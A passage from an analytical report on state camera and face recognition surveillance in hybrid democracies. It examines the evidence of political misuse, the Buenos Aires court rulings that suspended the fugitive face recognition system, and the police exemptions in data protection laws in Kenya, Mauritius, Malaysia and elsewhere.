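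Myanmar is a warning for hybrid democracies because a government that respects its own rules may lose power to one that does not. Soldiers can abolish a watchlist policy in a day, but they cannot search footage that the previous government has already deleted or use a link to the identity register that was never built. Short retention periods and separate databases therefore protect people after a coup, unlike promises of restraint.

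Elsewhere in Southeast Asia, the best-documented political surveillance has involved phones. In 2022 Citizen Lab found that Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, had infected the phones of at least 30 Thai activists, academics and others, many of them during pro-democracy protests. Traces on the phones proved the infections but not who had ordered them. Street cameras leave no such traces on the people they film, which may be one reason comparable proof about cameras is rare.

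There is no well-documented public case of police in the Philippines, including Davao, or in Malaysia using a safe city system against a political opponent. This is only modestly reassuring, since the police rarely have to disclose whom they searched for.

### Do people censor themselves?

Wakabi, the IDS report's co-editor, says activists and journalists are less willing to attend protests because they fear being arrested later. He does not say how many people the researchers asked or how they chose them.

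*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence from qualitative interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Interviewees described being more careful about what they said, whom they met and which activities they joined. Interviews are a good way to learn how fear changes behaviour, but these can't show what share of Ugandans or Zimbabweans behave this way, because the participants were not a random sample. They also cover surveillance in general, so they do not isolate the effect of cameras.

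Fear of phone surveillance is often easier to document. The Sunrise describes a report in which the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness warns that believing they are being watched can be enough to silence activists and journalists. Apple had warned one person in the article that spyware might have targeted his phone, which is a more personal threat than a camera that films everybody in the street.

In Kenya, Amnesty International interviewed 31 human rights defenders and held group discussions. Some said protesters avoided Safaricom because they feared it would share their location. Others had switched to basic phones, which can make people less safe because calls and texts on them are not encrypted. Semafor's *Kenya’s Safaricom faces abductions backlash* (2025) reports that government critics publicly gave up their Safaricom lines.

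These changes in behaviour are real even if Safaricom's denials are true. But surveillance alone cannot be assumed to explain a fall in protest when police are shooting demonstrators. Nine of the 31 activists had also received violent threats online, and one organiser said false claims that protesters were paid made people reluctant to join.

### How strong is each case?

In the table, "documented" means the evidence is direct observation, an official admission or court testimony. "Credibly alleged" means a specific account comes from someone in a position to know or from reporters who investigated it, but nobody has independently confirmed it. "Inferred" means the claim depends mainly on what the system could do, where the cameras are or what the government might want.

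| Claim | Tool | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador's intelligence agency watched police video | Cameras | Documented |
| Ecuador's agency used the video to follow critics | Cameras | Credibly alleged |
| Kenyan police used footage to pursue people after the 2024 protests | Cameras, perhaps not the safe city network | Documented |
| Kenyan police used footage against peaceful protesters | Same | Credibly alleged |
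| Kenyan police tracked a critic without a court order | Phone records | Documented in Mokaya's case |
| Kenyan abductors located activists through Safaricom | Phone records | Credibly alleged, denied |
| Kenyan software identified protesters automatically | Face recognition | Inferred |
| Huawei staff helped Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents | Phones and messages | Credibly alleged, denied |
| Ugandan police used face recognition after the 2020 protests | Face recognition | Credibly alleged |
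| Zimbabwe uses face recognition against critics | Face recognition | Inferred |
| Mozambique placed cameras to watch the opposition | Cameras | Inferred |
| Myanmar's army took over an elected government's system | Cameras | Documented |
| Myanmar's army used that system to find protesters | Cameras | Inferred |

None of the documented cases involves an automatic face match. Police in these countries may seldom use face recognition against protesters, or they may find its use easier to keep secret. People wrongly arrested because of a false match, as in Buenos Aires, know that the software was wrong, but a protester it identifies correctly may never learn that police used it.

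The documented cases came to light because a reporter turned the wrong switch, a police force disclosed what it had done, seeing nothing wrong with it, and a lawyer asked the right question in court. Access logs and regulators' inspections revealed none of them. As long as discovery depends on such luck, the number of known cases is a poor measure of how often misuse occurs.

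## Have courts stopped or limited face recognition in public places?

A judge in Buenos Aires suspended the city's live face recognition system in April 2022, and it has stayed off since. An expert later found that its watchlist included thousands of people no court was looking for. Judges in São Paulo also issued orders against Smart Sampa and face recognition in the metro, but those orders did not last. Even the Buenos Aires courts objected mainly to missing safeguards, and they allowed the city to restart the system once it puts those safeguards in place.

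### The legal test

Courts in many countries apply a proportionality test, which considers a measure's aim, its necessity, and the balance of benefit and harm. They also require the system to have a basis in law, meaning published rules that allow it and limit whom the police may search for. Finally, they require safeguards that let someone outside the police detect and correct misuse.

Courts seldom rule against a government's use of face recognition because of its aim, since catching fugitives is plainly legitimate. Judges find necessity and proportionality difficult to assess because they have to weigh arrests against a small intrusion on millions of people. They are also reluctant to overrule an elected government on how to fight crime. They can more easily check whether rules exist and whether anyone enforces them.

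In 2020, England's Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The court did not find the intrusion disproportionate. The force rewrote its rules and later resumed using the technology.

### The fugitive system in Buenos Aires

The mayor of Buenos Aires, Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, presented the Fugitive Facial Recognition System in 2019 and promised that it would search only for people wanted by the courts. The software took identity numbers from CONARC, the national database of arrest warrants, used them to fetch photographs from the national identity register, and loaded the photographs into the search engine behind the cameras. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) reports that this process ran automatically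 and without monitoring.

Danaide, an Argentine company, installed the system. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court* names NtechLab, a Russian company, as the reported supplier of the recognition software. The city had bought 300 licences, which it could move between cameras, but did not own the software.

Wrongful detentions began almost immediately. In the best-known case, police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days in 2019 because a warrant for another man with the same name carried his identity number. According to a 2019 city government note, police using the system had handed 1,648 people over to the courts and had stopped another 141 whom no court wanted ("false positives"). If the two figures do not overlap, about 8 percent of those stopped were not wanted. In the first year of São Paulo's system, about 9 percent of stops ended in release.

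The city blamed the courts and the operators of the warrant database for these errors, and said there had been none since it adjusted the system in September 2019. But the official in charge of the database warned in November 2021 that using it for face recognition could still cause wrongful detentions. Roberto Gallardo, the judge who suspended the system in 2022, rejected the city's argument. He reasoned that a government that chooses to run a system on a faulty database is responsible for the results.

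### How the claimants got evidence

ODIA, an Argentine digital rights group, sued the city in 2020 using an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. Two residents and the Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS), a human rights organisation, later joined the case.

The city replied that none of the claimants had suffered anything that other citizens had not. In many legal systems that argument could have ended the case, because people can rarely prove that a camera compared their face with a watchlist. But the city's constitution lets any resident, or any organisation that defends collective rights, bring an *amparo* over discrimination or harm to those rights, so the claimants did not have to show that the system had identified them.

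They still needed evidence of how the police used the system, and the police held most of it. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with the same difficulty in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Police had tracked down a man after his solo protest in the Moscow metro, and he could not prove they had used face recognition. The court accepted that they had, since the government offered no other explanation and Russian law did not require police to record such searches. Russia had already left the European human rights system, so the ruling was unlikely to change anything in Moscow.

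In Buenos Aires, Gallardo gathered evidence himself. He inspected the police monitoring centre in November 2021 and questioned the officials who ran the system. He then asked the national justice ministry for the list of wanted people, and the identity register for a list of everyone whose data it had sent the city. Comparing these lists, neither of which the city police controlled, exposed the problem. Rival parties governed the city and the country at the time, which may have made the national agencies more willing to help.

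The judge let the claimants examine the second list at the court. The two residents reported that it included their own names and those of politicians, athletes and celebrities.

### What the expert found

Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022 and ordered the federal airport police to examine its computers. The expert's July 2022 report contradicted much of what city officials had told the court. *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), in which Judge Elena Liberatori later decided the case, sets out both accounts.

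| What the city had said | What the expert found |
|---|---|
| The system searches only for people in the warrant database | 8,045 people in the search engine's table were not in that database |
| Loading is automatic and leaves no room for discretion | Someone had entered records by hand, including 84 marked "Interpol" |
| The identity register sends no biometric data | The city had built its own bank of face images from the register |
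| The system has been off since April 2020 | Someone used it occasionally until 12 December 2020 |

About a fifth of the 40,689 people in the search engine should not have been there. City law forbids the police to load anyone who is not in the warrant database unless a judge orders it. The case was much easier to win than most complaints about function creep because the system's purpose was written into law and there were records of the police going beyond it.

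Liberatori gives a higher figure, 15,459 people searched for without any legal basis, which Amnesty International (2026) and other groups repeat. She added the 8,045 people to another 7,414 in a file the city used to update the system. Her total would count anyone in both groups twice, so the lower figure is safer, and it undermines the city's defence just as much.

The most quoted number in the case is the 9.9 million requests that the city made to the identity register between April 2019 and March 2022, when about 40,000 people were wanted. The first 9.4 million requests concerned about 7.1 million different people, so repeated updates of the same 40,000 photographs cannot explain the total. The search engine held far fewer than 7 million people, however, so the total does not mean that the cameras were searching for that many. The city's agreement with the register also covered identity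 checks in criminal investigations, so some requests may have had nothing to do with the cameras. Nobody has publicly explained the roughly 508,000 requests made during an 11-week period that began in December 2021, when face recognition was supposedly off.

The expert also could not establish who had done what. Some accounts had names such as "Admin", "Testing" and "temporal" and belonged to no identifiable person, and 17 accounts had administrator rights. Gaps in the numbering suggested that someone had permanently deleted 356 people from the watchlist by hand. Databases can also skip a number when an entry fails. But if the expert was right, nobody can now check why the police were looking for those people. Leandro Colombo Viña, whom the expert named as an example of a false positive, was still on the watchlist although no court wanted him.

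The expert and two technical observers from the city's own police concluded that the system had errors and inconsistencies that should have been fixed before launch.

### The rulings and their conditions

Days after the expert finished, the city's top court removed Gallardo from the case at the city government's request, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported. In December 2021, an appeals court had rejected an earlier attempt to remove him, in which the city complained that he was gathering evidence nobody had asked for. The evidence stayed in the file after his removal, and Liberatori relied on it to rule against the system.

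On 7 September 2022 she ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, without the protections the law required. She annulled everything the security ministry had done with it without a verifiable court order. She also barred a restart until two oversight bodies, a special committee of the city legislature and the city's ombudsman, were working properly.

The city had cited both bodies in its defence as proof that the system was under control. But a year after the law created the committee, the legislature had not appointed it. The ombudsman had not received the technical information that the ministry had to send every year, and the ministry's internal auditor had not examined the system.

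Both sides appealed. On 28 April 2023 the city's administrative appeals court upheld the ruling and added two conditions. The oversight bodies must have the software tested to see whether it affects people differently according to their personal characteristics. The city must also explain the system and its rules to residents through neighbourhood security forums, and pass the residents' comments to the ministry.

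The conditions are weaker than they look, because the order does not specify how large a difference between groups would keep the system off. Residents can comment but cannot block anything, and the ministry decides which suggestions to adopt. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) still said the decision confirmed what the claimants had denounced, which is fair about the lack of oversight.

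ODIA and the two residents wanted the court to strike down the whole system. The judges called that "premature" because nobody had yet seen it operate with the controls the law provided, and they warned against replacing elected bodies with government by judges. The courts therefore decided the case on legality and safeguards. CELS had argued that police had many less harmful ways to find fugitives, but the courts never ruled on whether a properly supervised system would be necessary and proportionate.

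The two residents also asked how many more people would have disappeared if Argentina's last dictatorship had had such a system. The appeals court dismissed the question as hypothetical and added that a dictatorship can abuse any public policy, including education and health. That is true, but a searchable database of faces is more useful to secret police than education or health policy is. Myanmar's army took over a working camera network only two months after an elected government had switched it on.

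### Why the audit has taken so long

In February 2024 a court kept Buenos Aires' facial recognition network suspended because the parties could not agree on how to audit it. The court told the city and the civil society groups to work out an institutional framework and a budget, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

The terms of the purchase had made the system difficult to audit. The city had told the court that it had only licensed a service and did not own the source code, which the developer would not reveal. When the question of an audit came up, the contractor said that it too held only a licence and could not provide information about another company's product. Costa's *Sistema de reconocimiento facial de prófugos* describes the procurement and the trade secrets as two "blind spots" in the appeals court's decision,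 which ordered tests of the software without ensuring that anyone had a right to inspect its source code.

Abel describes three possible audits. In a "black box" audit, auditors feed faces into the system and check the results. In the second kind, they examine the data and its effects on privacy, and in the deepest, they take the software apart and test each module. A black box audit should be enough to show whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, which Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured by filming volunteers. But it would not have revealed the 8,045 people who should not have been on the watchlist, because finding them required access to the database. An audit that covers only accuracy would therefore miss the misuse that led the courts to act.

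Amnesty International wrote in August 2026 that the system was still suspended. In October, Abel reported that the court had lifted the suspension on condition that the system can be audited, but that the parties were still considering which type of audit to use. The original system has therefore not been cleared to run.

The system may never run again because the city wants a different supplier and has reportedly already hired Clearview, a US company known for building its database from photographs on the internet. Under the new plan, judges would request each watchlist entry instead of the software copying the whole warrant database, and the supplier could not use the city's footage to train its own AI. Both changes would narrow the system considerably, though a new product would also need new tests.

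### How much did the case change?

The city had already stopped using the system regularly in March 2020, when masks made recognition unreliable, before the courts suspended it. But the security minister told Gallardo in 2021 that the system had taken more than 2,000 criminals off the streets and that he was interested in using it again once people stopped wearing masks. Without the suspension, the city would probably have restarted it in 2022.

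The city has meanwhile kept expanding and renewing the rest of its surveillance network, with fixed and mobile cameras, drones, airborne systems and equipment in patrol cars. Amnesty International says the government refuses to disclose the devices' locations, citing public security. The ruling covers live searches for fugitives, so it does little to limit ordinary filming.

The Buenos Aires ruling does not bind the rest of Argentina. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that similar systems are advancing in several provinces. Mendoza has issued a decree that allows face recognition for arrest warrants, missing people and checks on house arrest under a court order, according to *Este es el decreto que reglamenta el reconocimiento facial en las cámaras* (Yori). A written list of purposes gives a future claimant something to enforce, as it did in Buenos Aires, but someone still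 has to bring a case.

### São Paulo

In 2018 a judge ordered ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, to switch off platform-door cameras that recorded passengers' reactions to advertisements. The courts later made the company pay damages. The success lasted, but it was against a company with a commercial motive rather than the police.

Challenges to public security systems have been less successful. In 2020, public defenders and civil society groups went to court to obtain documents about the state metro company's plan for face recognition, and then sued to stop it. In March 2022 a judge barred the company from using the technology, though not from installing the cameras. The order was later changed. In May 2023 another judge suspended the tender for Smart Sampa, citing risks to privacy and the risk of discrimination against Black people. An appeals judge lifted that suspension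 within a week, and the city signed the contract later that year.

| Order | Target | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, April 2022 | Live search for fugitives | Prevented a restart |
| Buenos Aires, September 2022 | Same | Kept it off and annulled searches without a court order |
| Buenos Aires, April 2023 | Same | Kept it off, but refused a permanent ban |
| Buenos Aires, February 2024 | Same | Delayed a restart until the parties agree on an audit |
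| São Paulo, March 2022 | State metro | Delayed face recognition |
| São Paulo, May 2023 | Smart Sampa tender | Delayed the purchase by days |

None of these six orders shut down a system that was producing arrests every day. Judges may find it easier to stop a plan or prolong a pause, because officials cannot then list fugitives who would have escaped without the system. That favours suing early, but early claimants have little evidence of harm, and the São Paulo judge who suspended the tender could cite only risks. The Buenos Aires claimants had both advantages, because the system was temporarily off and they had a year of records from when it was on.

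### Why such cases are harder to win elsewhere

Freedom House rates Argentina and Brazil as Free, and all seven hybrid democracies as Partly Free. Even in Buenos Aires, the judge who uncovered the evidence was removed from the case. The judge who took over reached much the same conclusion, but where the executive has more influence over appointments, removing one judge might be enough to end a lawsuit. The Buenos Aires result is therefore stronger evidence that a court can stop or limit face recognition than that courts in Kenya or Mexico are likely to do so.

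Courts in several other buyer countries have nevertheless limited the collection of biometric or identity data. The Philippine Supreme Court struck down a national identity system in 1998, partly because the president had created it without a law. In Mauritius, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the government could take fingerprints for identity cards but not store them indefinitely. Kenya's High Court halted a new identity card in 2021 because the government had not carried out an impact assessment, and Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a biometric register of phone users in 2022. A challenge to street cameras would rely on much the same principles. A claimant in Malaysia would have a weaker legal basis, since the constitution does not mention privacy.

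However, an identity register is much easier to challenge in court than a camera network. The government has to announce it, everyone knows they must enrol, and the law creating it is public. A camera network can begin with a confidential contract, and people it identifies may never find out. In countries where claimants must show personal harm, a case can fail for that reason alone.

Cost is another obstacle. An *amparo* is free in Buenos Aires, and the appeals court did not make the claimants pay the city's costs for the arguments they lost. Where the loser normally pays both sides' legal costs, a small organisation risks bankruptcy if it sues over a system it knows little about.

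Governments can also refuse to produce evidence on national security grounds. A judge can overcome this more easily if another institution has its own record of what the police did. Argentina's identity register, for example, had kept a list of every request from the city. If the police hold the watchlist, the photographs and the only search log, a judge has nothing to check their account against.

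## Do data protection laws and regulators bind the police?

Most data protection laws in the countries that buy safe city systems bind the police only loosely. Malaysia's law does not apply to the government at all, Brazil's does not apply to public security, and Kenya and Mauritius let a member of the government lift most of the rules. The regulators of Kenya, Mauritius, Brazil and the Philippines are not known to have fined the police over a street camera network or refused to let them run one. Serbia's regulator obstructed such a network, because Serbian law covers the police.

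A data protection authority can inspect a police system without waiting for a lawsuit. An authority with enough power could have found the misuse in Buenos Aires before anyone went to court.

### What the rules would require of a safe city

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law, 2019) is typical. It requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Police cannot ask everyone on a street for consent, but they can rely on a clause that covers "any task carried out by a public authority", which is broad enough to cover almost any camera.

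Face recognition is harder to justify because processing biometric data also requires a legal ground from a shorter list. The ground that best fits the police covers processing necessary to carry out their obligations, so they would have to name a duty they cannot perform without face recognition. Kenya's definition of biometric data lists fingerprints, retinas and earlobes but not faces. These are only examples, so faces probably count.

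The purpose limit forbids the police to use data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. This rules out much function creep, but only if somebody has recorded the original purpose, as the law in Buenos Aires did. Kenya's Act helps because organisations that have to register must describe their purposes in a register that anyone can inspect.

The retention limit is vaguer. The police may keep data only as long as "reasonably necessary", with no maximum number of days. A force that wanted to keep number-plate records for a year could argue that some investigations take a year.

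The police must submit an impact assessment to the Data Commissioner 60 days before starting any high-risk processing. Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* list ten kinds of high-risk processing. The government's planned camera network fits at least five of them, including large-scale monitoring of public places, biometric processing and the linking of separate databases. The official template includes a question on whether the same result is possible without personal data. To answer it honestly, the police would need to compare cameras with police patrols, as the Medellín study did, and face recognition with ordinary video.

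The commissioner can audit systems, demand documents, search premises with a warrant and order changes. People can ask to see their data, have errors corrected and claim compensation, including for distress. They also have a right not to face significant decisions that a computer makes alone. That right offers little protection against a false match, because once an operator clicks "confirm", the computer has not made the decision alone.

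The rules cover suppliers too. A company that handles data for the police needs a written contract that lets the police inspect its work and requires it to return or delete the data when the work ends. If the company uses the data for anything other than that work, it takes on the full legal responsibility of a controller, the body that decides why and how to process data.

### How Kenya's police escape the rules

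Section 51 of the Act exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest". A court could have tested whether processing was "necessary", but the regulations largely remove that test. They treat anything that a national security organ does with personal data "in furtherance of their mandate" as national security. Kenya's constitution defines the national security organs as the defence forces, the intelligence service and the police. Using a camera to find stolen cars could therefore count as national security because the police operate it.

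The police could also rely on the public interest exemption. The regulations define it to include "appropriate action in relation to suspected unlawful activity", which describes most police work.

A good lawyer could still find weaknesses in these exemptions:

- Even exempt bodies must follow the principles of lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security. A watchlist full of expired warrants would arguably break the rule on data quality. The limits on purpose and retention are not among the principles that survive.
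- A body that wants the national security exemption must apply to a minister for a certificate. The regulations do not make clear whether this includes the police, whose work they already treat as national security. If it does, a claimant could ask to see the certificate.
- The Act lets the minister make regulations only to put its provisions into effect. A court could decide that the minister had no power to drop the necessity test.
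- Safaricom, which built the network in Nairobi and Mombasa, is not a national security organ, so it cannot claim the automatic exemption.

No Kenyan court is known to have ruled on any of these arguments in a case about police cameras.

### Mauritius and the prime minister's certificate

On paper, the law in Mauritius is stricter. *The Data Protection Act 2017* (Government of Mauritius, 2017) allows exceptions only where they are "necessary and proportionate" in a democratic society, and it expressly counts facial images as biometric data. However, the prime minister can lift any provision that they consider an obstacle to national security, defence or public security. In a court challenge, a certificate signed by the prime minister is "conclusive evidence", so the judge cannot ask whether the threat was real.

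A safe city's only declared purpose is public security, so a prime minister could easily justify a certificate for one. The decision is also not very independent of the police, since a report on Mauritius for the UN Human Rights Council lists the Defence and Home Affairs Division as part of the prime minister's office.

The police may not need a certificate to obtain names for the faces they film. Mauritius's data protection law binds the state, but it excludes exchanges of information between public agencies "on a need-to-know basis". The police could argue that searching the identity register is such an exchange, in which case the law would not cover the link between the cameras and the register.

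### The exemptions compared

| Country and law | Clause | What it exempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2019 | Section 51(2)(b) and regulation 54 | Processing necessary for national security or public interest, with police work treated as national security |
| Mauritius, 2017 | Sections 44(4) and 3(4)(a) | Whatever the prime minister certifies, and need-to-know exchanges between agencies |
| Zambia, 2021 | Part on exemptions | Processing for national security, defence and public order, and for criminal investigations |
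| Brazil, 2018 | Article 4(III) | Processing exclusively for public security, defence, state security or criminal investigation |
| Philippines, 2012 | Section 4(e) | Information that law enforcement agencies need for their legal functions |
| Malaysia, 2010 | Section 3(1) | The federal and state governments |
| Indonesia, 2022 | Articles 15, 17(2) and 50 | Many rights and duties where defence, security or law enforcement is at stake |

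Malaysia's exclusion of the police from its data protection law is the most complete. A shopping centre in Kuala Lumpur has to follow the law when it films customers, but the police don't have to follow it when they film the street outside. Parliament amended the law in 2024 and left the exclusion in place.

Indonesia's law comes closest to addressing the problem directly. Article 17 requires a notice wherever cameras are used in public places and forbids using them to identify a person. But it exempts crime prevention and law enforcement from both rules, and these are the main reasons a government would buy a safe city package.

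Brazil's exemption was supposed to be temporary, as the law calls for a separate statute on public security that provides for proportionate measures and due process. Congress had still not passed one when police began making arrests using São Paulo's cameras in November 2024. In the Philippines, the implementing rules narrow the exemption by applying it only to the minimum extent necessary and keeping the duty to protect the data.

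### Can the regulator say no?

The Mauritian regulator has more power than Kenya's to stop a system before it starts. If an impact assessment shows a high risk, the police must consult the Data Protection Office, which "shall prohibit" processing that does not comply with the Act. In Kenya, the commissioner may give written advice, but if the commissioner does not reply within 60 days, the law treats the assessment as approved. An understaffed office could thus approve a national face recognition network by missing the deadline. The police can choose whether to publish the assessment.

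The commissioner can issue an enforcement notice later, but must give at least 21 days to comply. The maximum fine is 5 million shillings (about $38,000), or 1 percent of annual turnover for a business if that is lower. Five million shillings is 0.02 percent of the 25 billion shillings that the government may spend on its new cameras. In Mauritius, the fine for ignoring an enforcement notice is at most 50,000 rupees, a little over $1,000. Both laws also allow prison terms of up to two years, which may worry an individual official more than the fine.

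Compensation could cost the Kenyan police much more than a fine, since the Act does not cap it. If a court awarded 50,000 shillings each to 1,000 people whom the police had wrongly put on a watchlist, the total would be ten times the maximum fine.

It is unclear whether any of these governments assessed the risks first. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, reports the Institute of Development Studies' finding that none of the 11 African governments it studied carried out a human rights risk assessment before starting. Those governments did not necessarily break their own data protection laws. Kenya's first network dates from 2014, five years before its Data Protection Act. In Mauritius, the police signed their leases in December 2017, the same month the president signed the Data Protection Act. That Act took effect before the cameras were working,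 so the police would have needed an assessment unless an exemption applied.

If they wrote one, it did not become well known. A study of the project for the Hoover Institution found little public information about it and had to rely on accounts from members of parliament, journalists and civil society groups.

### Who appoints the regulators, and what have they done?

Kenya's process for appointing its data commissioner is fairly strong. The Public Service Commission interviews candidates in public and gives the president three names, and the National Assembly must approve the president's choice. The commissioner serves a single six-year term, so has no incentive to please the government in order to be reappointed. The National Assembly allocates the office's budget, and the office may also accept grants.

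The first commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office in November 2020 for a term due to end in November 2026. A successor nominated by President Ruto will therefore probably review any assessment of his government's new camera network.

Mauritian law gives the Data Protection Office "complete independence" and requires its commissioner to be a barrister of at least five years' standing. The section that creates the office does not set an appointment procedure or a term for the commissioner. According to Appleby's *Data Protection Guide 2023* (2022), the office is under a ministry. A minister cannot lawfully tell the commissioner what to decide, but the office may still depend on the ministry for staff and money.

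Brazil's president appoints the directors of the national data protection authority with the Senate's approval. In the Philippines, the president alone appoints the privacy commissioner and two deputies. Both regulators depend on the national budget.

In 2023 Kenya's data protection regulator fined a school 4.55 million shillings for publishing photographs of pupils without their parents' consent, and a Nairobi nightclub 1.85 million for using a customer's image. In 2024 the police used camera footage to pursue protesters, and the regulator is not known to have penalised them. The exemption probably explains the difference, though a regulator may also hesitate to confront the police.

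Brazil's data protection authority can request impact reports on public security systems and give opinions on them, but the law does not let it fine public bodies. The Philippine commission issued rules for camera systems in 2024. Such rules can improve ordinary practice, but they do not remove the exemption for law enforcement.

### Belgrade's thousand cameras

In early 2019 Serbia's interior minister announced that the police would install 1,000 Huawei cameras with face and number-plate recognition at 800 places in Belgrade. SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, asked for documents on the purchase and the legal basis. A new data protection law that followed EU rules took effect that August. Unlike most of the laws in the table, it required the police themselves to assess the impact of high-risk processing.

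In November 2019 the data protection commissioner, Milan Marinović, found that the assessment the police had submitted did not meet the law's requirements. SHARE and two other groups had criticised it on similar grounds, including that it did not show the system was necessary. The police revised the assessment, but they still had no clear authority under Serbian law to collect the biometric data of everybody on a street.

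The government then proposed a police law in 2021 that would have authorised biometric surveillance in public places. It withdrew the draft that September after objections from civil society groups and European politicians. It published a second draft in December 2022 and withdrew it within weeks.

The result was a partial success. The commissioner's decision and the failed bills left the police without a clear legal basis for live face recognition, but the cameras stayed up and the network grew. The police have said they do not use face recognition on it, but outsiders have no reliable way to check. The police also had other tools, and in December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used phone-unlocking equipment and spyware against journalists and activists.

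Serbia resembles a hybrid democracy in many ways, so its experience is more relevant to Kenya than that of Britain or France. But Serbia was seeking to join the EU, which gave European critics unusual influence. The commissioner also had no power to block the two bills, and won with the help of campaigners who publicised his opinion and mobilised opposition to both.

### How large is the legal gap in Africa?

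According to Biometric Update, the Institute of Development Studies found that almost none of the 11 African countries in its 2026 report has a specific law on public cameras, face recognition or AI. The report's co-editor, Wairagala Wakabi, told CIVICUS that none has a legal framework that can balance security and human rights.

Kenya and Mauritius both have general laws that specifically mention large-scale monitoring of public places, but the police can escape them. Biometric Update describes the result as a "legal vacuum", which is too simple for these two countries. Tony Roberts, the other co-editor, is more precise in Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026), where he refers to growth without "adequate" regulation.

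An earlier review sets out what adequate regulation might contain. Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Surveillance Law in Africa*, compared the laws of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan against nine principles drawn from three international documents:

1. **Competent judicial authority:** a judge who understands digital technology and human rights authorises the surveillance.
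2. **Legality:** the law names the agencies that may carry it out and punishes all other surveillance.
3. **Legitimate aim:** the law defines narrow aims, such as preventing terrorism or crimes that carry at least ten years in prison.
4. **Reasonable grounds:** the judge tests whether there is a serious threat and a high probability of finding useful evidence.
5. **Necessity:** no less invasive method would work.
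6. **Proportionality:** the scope and duration match the need.
7. **Notification:** the target learns of the surveillance at the earliest appropriate time and can appeal.
8. **Transparency:** annual reports give the number of requests and authorisations, and the grounds for them.
9. **Independent oversight:** a public body checks how the agencies use their powers.

These principles suit phone tapping better than street cameras, because no judge can approve the filming of each passer-by. The nearest equivalent to a phone tap is a watchlist entry, which concerns a named person. Buenos Aires's new plan reflects this similarity by having judges request each entry. The ten-year threshold would also change what police can use the cameras for. In São Paulo, for example, they could no longer use them to find people who owe child support.

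Better-worded laws would achieve little without enforcement. Roberts and colleagues found that state agencies had violated privacy rights in all six countries, but they found no prosecutions of the officials responsible. The Institute of Development Studies' summary of the review, *Surveillance laws are failing to protect privacy rights*, adds that none of these officials had resigned or lost their jobs. In Egypt and Sudan, emergency or security laws could override any existing protections. South Africa's constitutional court, by contrast, suspended parts of the country's surveillance law so that protections could be added.

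### New laws in 2025 and 2026

Several recent laws have made surveillance easier. Mexico abolished its independent data protection authority in March 2025 and moved its duties to a ministry. In July the country passed an intelligence law that gives security agencies access to many public and private databases, including biometric and vehicle records. Ecuador passed an intelligence law in June 2025 that let the authorities demand data without a court order, though the Constitutional Court suspended some of its provisions that August.

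Zambia's two cyber laws of April 2025 mainly concern communications and online offences, so they do little to regulate street cameras. Malaysia's Data Sharing Act took effect the same month. It sets a procedure for federal agencies to exchange data, but the country's main data protection law still does not cover them.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would restrict live face recognition in public places. Its exceptions include arrest warrants and the recapture of fugitives, the main uses of São Paulo's Smart Sampa system, so it would probably leave most of the city's searches lawful. The bill would require a judge's approval to use the technology in a criminal investigation.

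Regulators can also act without waiting for parliament. South Africa's regulator has published a draft code on security cameras, which includes retention and deletion among an organisation's core duties, according to Polity's *CCTV footage* (2026). To comply with the code, Polity advises organisations to treat face recognition as a separate decision with its own risks rather than simply leave it switched on. A similar approach in Kenya or Mauritius would make it harder for police to add face recognition to ordinary cameras unnoticed.

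Mauritius's data protection commissioner says in Biometric Update's *There's no digital ID without data protection* that the country is aligning its law with EU rules and seeking an EU adequacy assessment in 2026. A favourable decision would let companies transfer personal data from the EU more easily, which gives Mauritius an outside reason to reform. The European Commission must consider how public authorities can obtain data when it makes that decision, so the prime minister's conclusive certificate could become an obstacle.

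### Is a weak law better than none?

Bulelani Jili, a Georgetown University professor whom CMS cites, warns that even introducing laws could be dangerous, because governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation that criminalises ordinary citizens. The new Mexican and Ecuadorian laws support his warning, as do Kenya's regulations, which let the police cite a general rule instead of explaining why a particular use of data is necessary for national security.

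The opposing argument is that even a weak law gives claimants something to enforce. When Kenya's High Court halted the identity card over the missing impact assessment, it enforced a duty that the Data Protection Act had created two years earlier. Kenya Law lists 143 judgments that cite the Act. The first ten include cases against a bank, a university and a hotel, but none has the police in its title. Kenyans use the law, but apparently much less against the police than against other organisations.

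Whether a weak law does harm depends on what people could do without it. Kenyans have a constitutional right to privacy that a statutory exemption cannot abolish, so they probably gain more from the Act than they lose. Malaysia's law gives people filmed by the police no new rights, but it also puts no new obstacles in their way. The Mauritian certificate is worse than having no provision at all, because it stops judges from examining a question they could otherwise have decided.

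Duties that apply before a system starts, such as an impact assessment or a registered purpose, are therefore worth having even in an imperfect law. But Jili is right to be suspicious of laws that mainly authorise the police to collect or share data, and campaigners who demand only "a law on face recognition" may get one of these. For example, if Serbia's parliament had passed either police bill, the commissioner would have lost his strongest objection to the cameras in Belgrade.

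## Can parliaments, auditors, journalists and voters check a purchase?

Where data protection law exempts the police, the purchase may be the best chance to set limits, because a government needs others to fund and approve a camera network. Checks by parliaments, auditors, journalists and voters have delayed deals and exposed waste, but they have rarely changed how police use a working system. Safe Philippines, the one large project that a government abandoned before building anything, collapsed mainly because its Chinese loan came too late.

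### Where somebody can object

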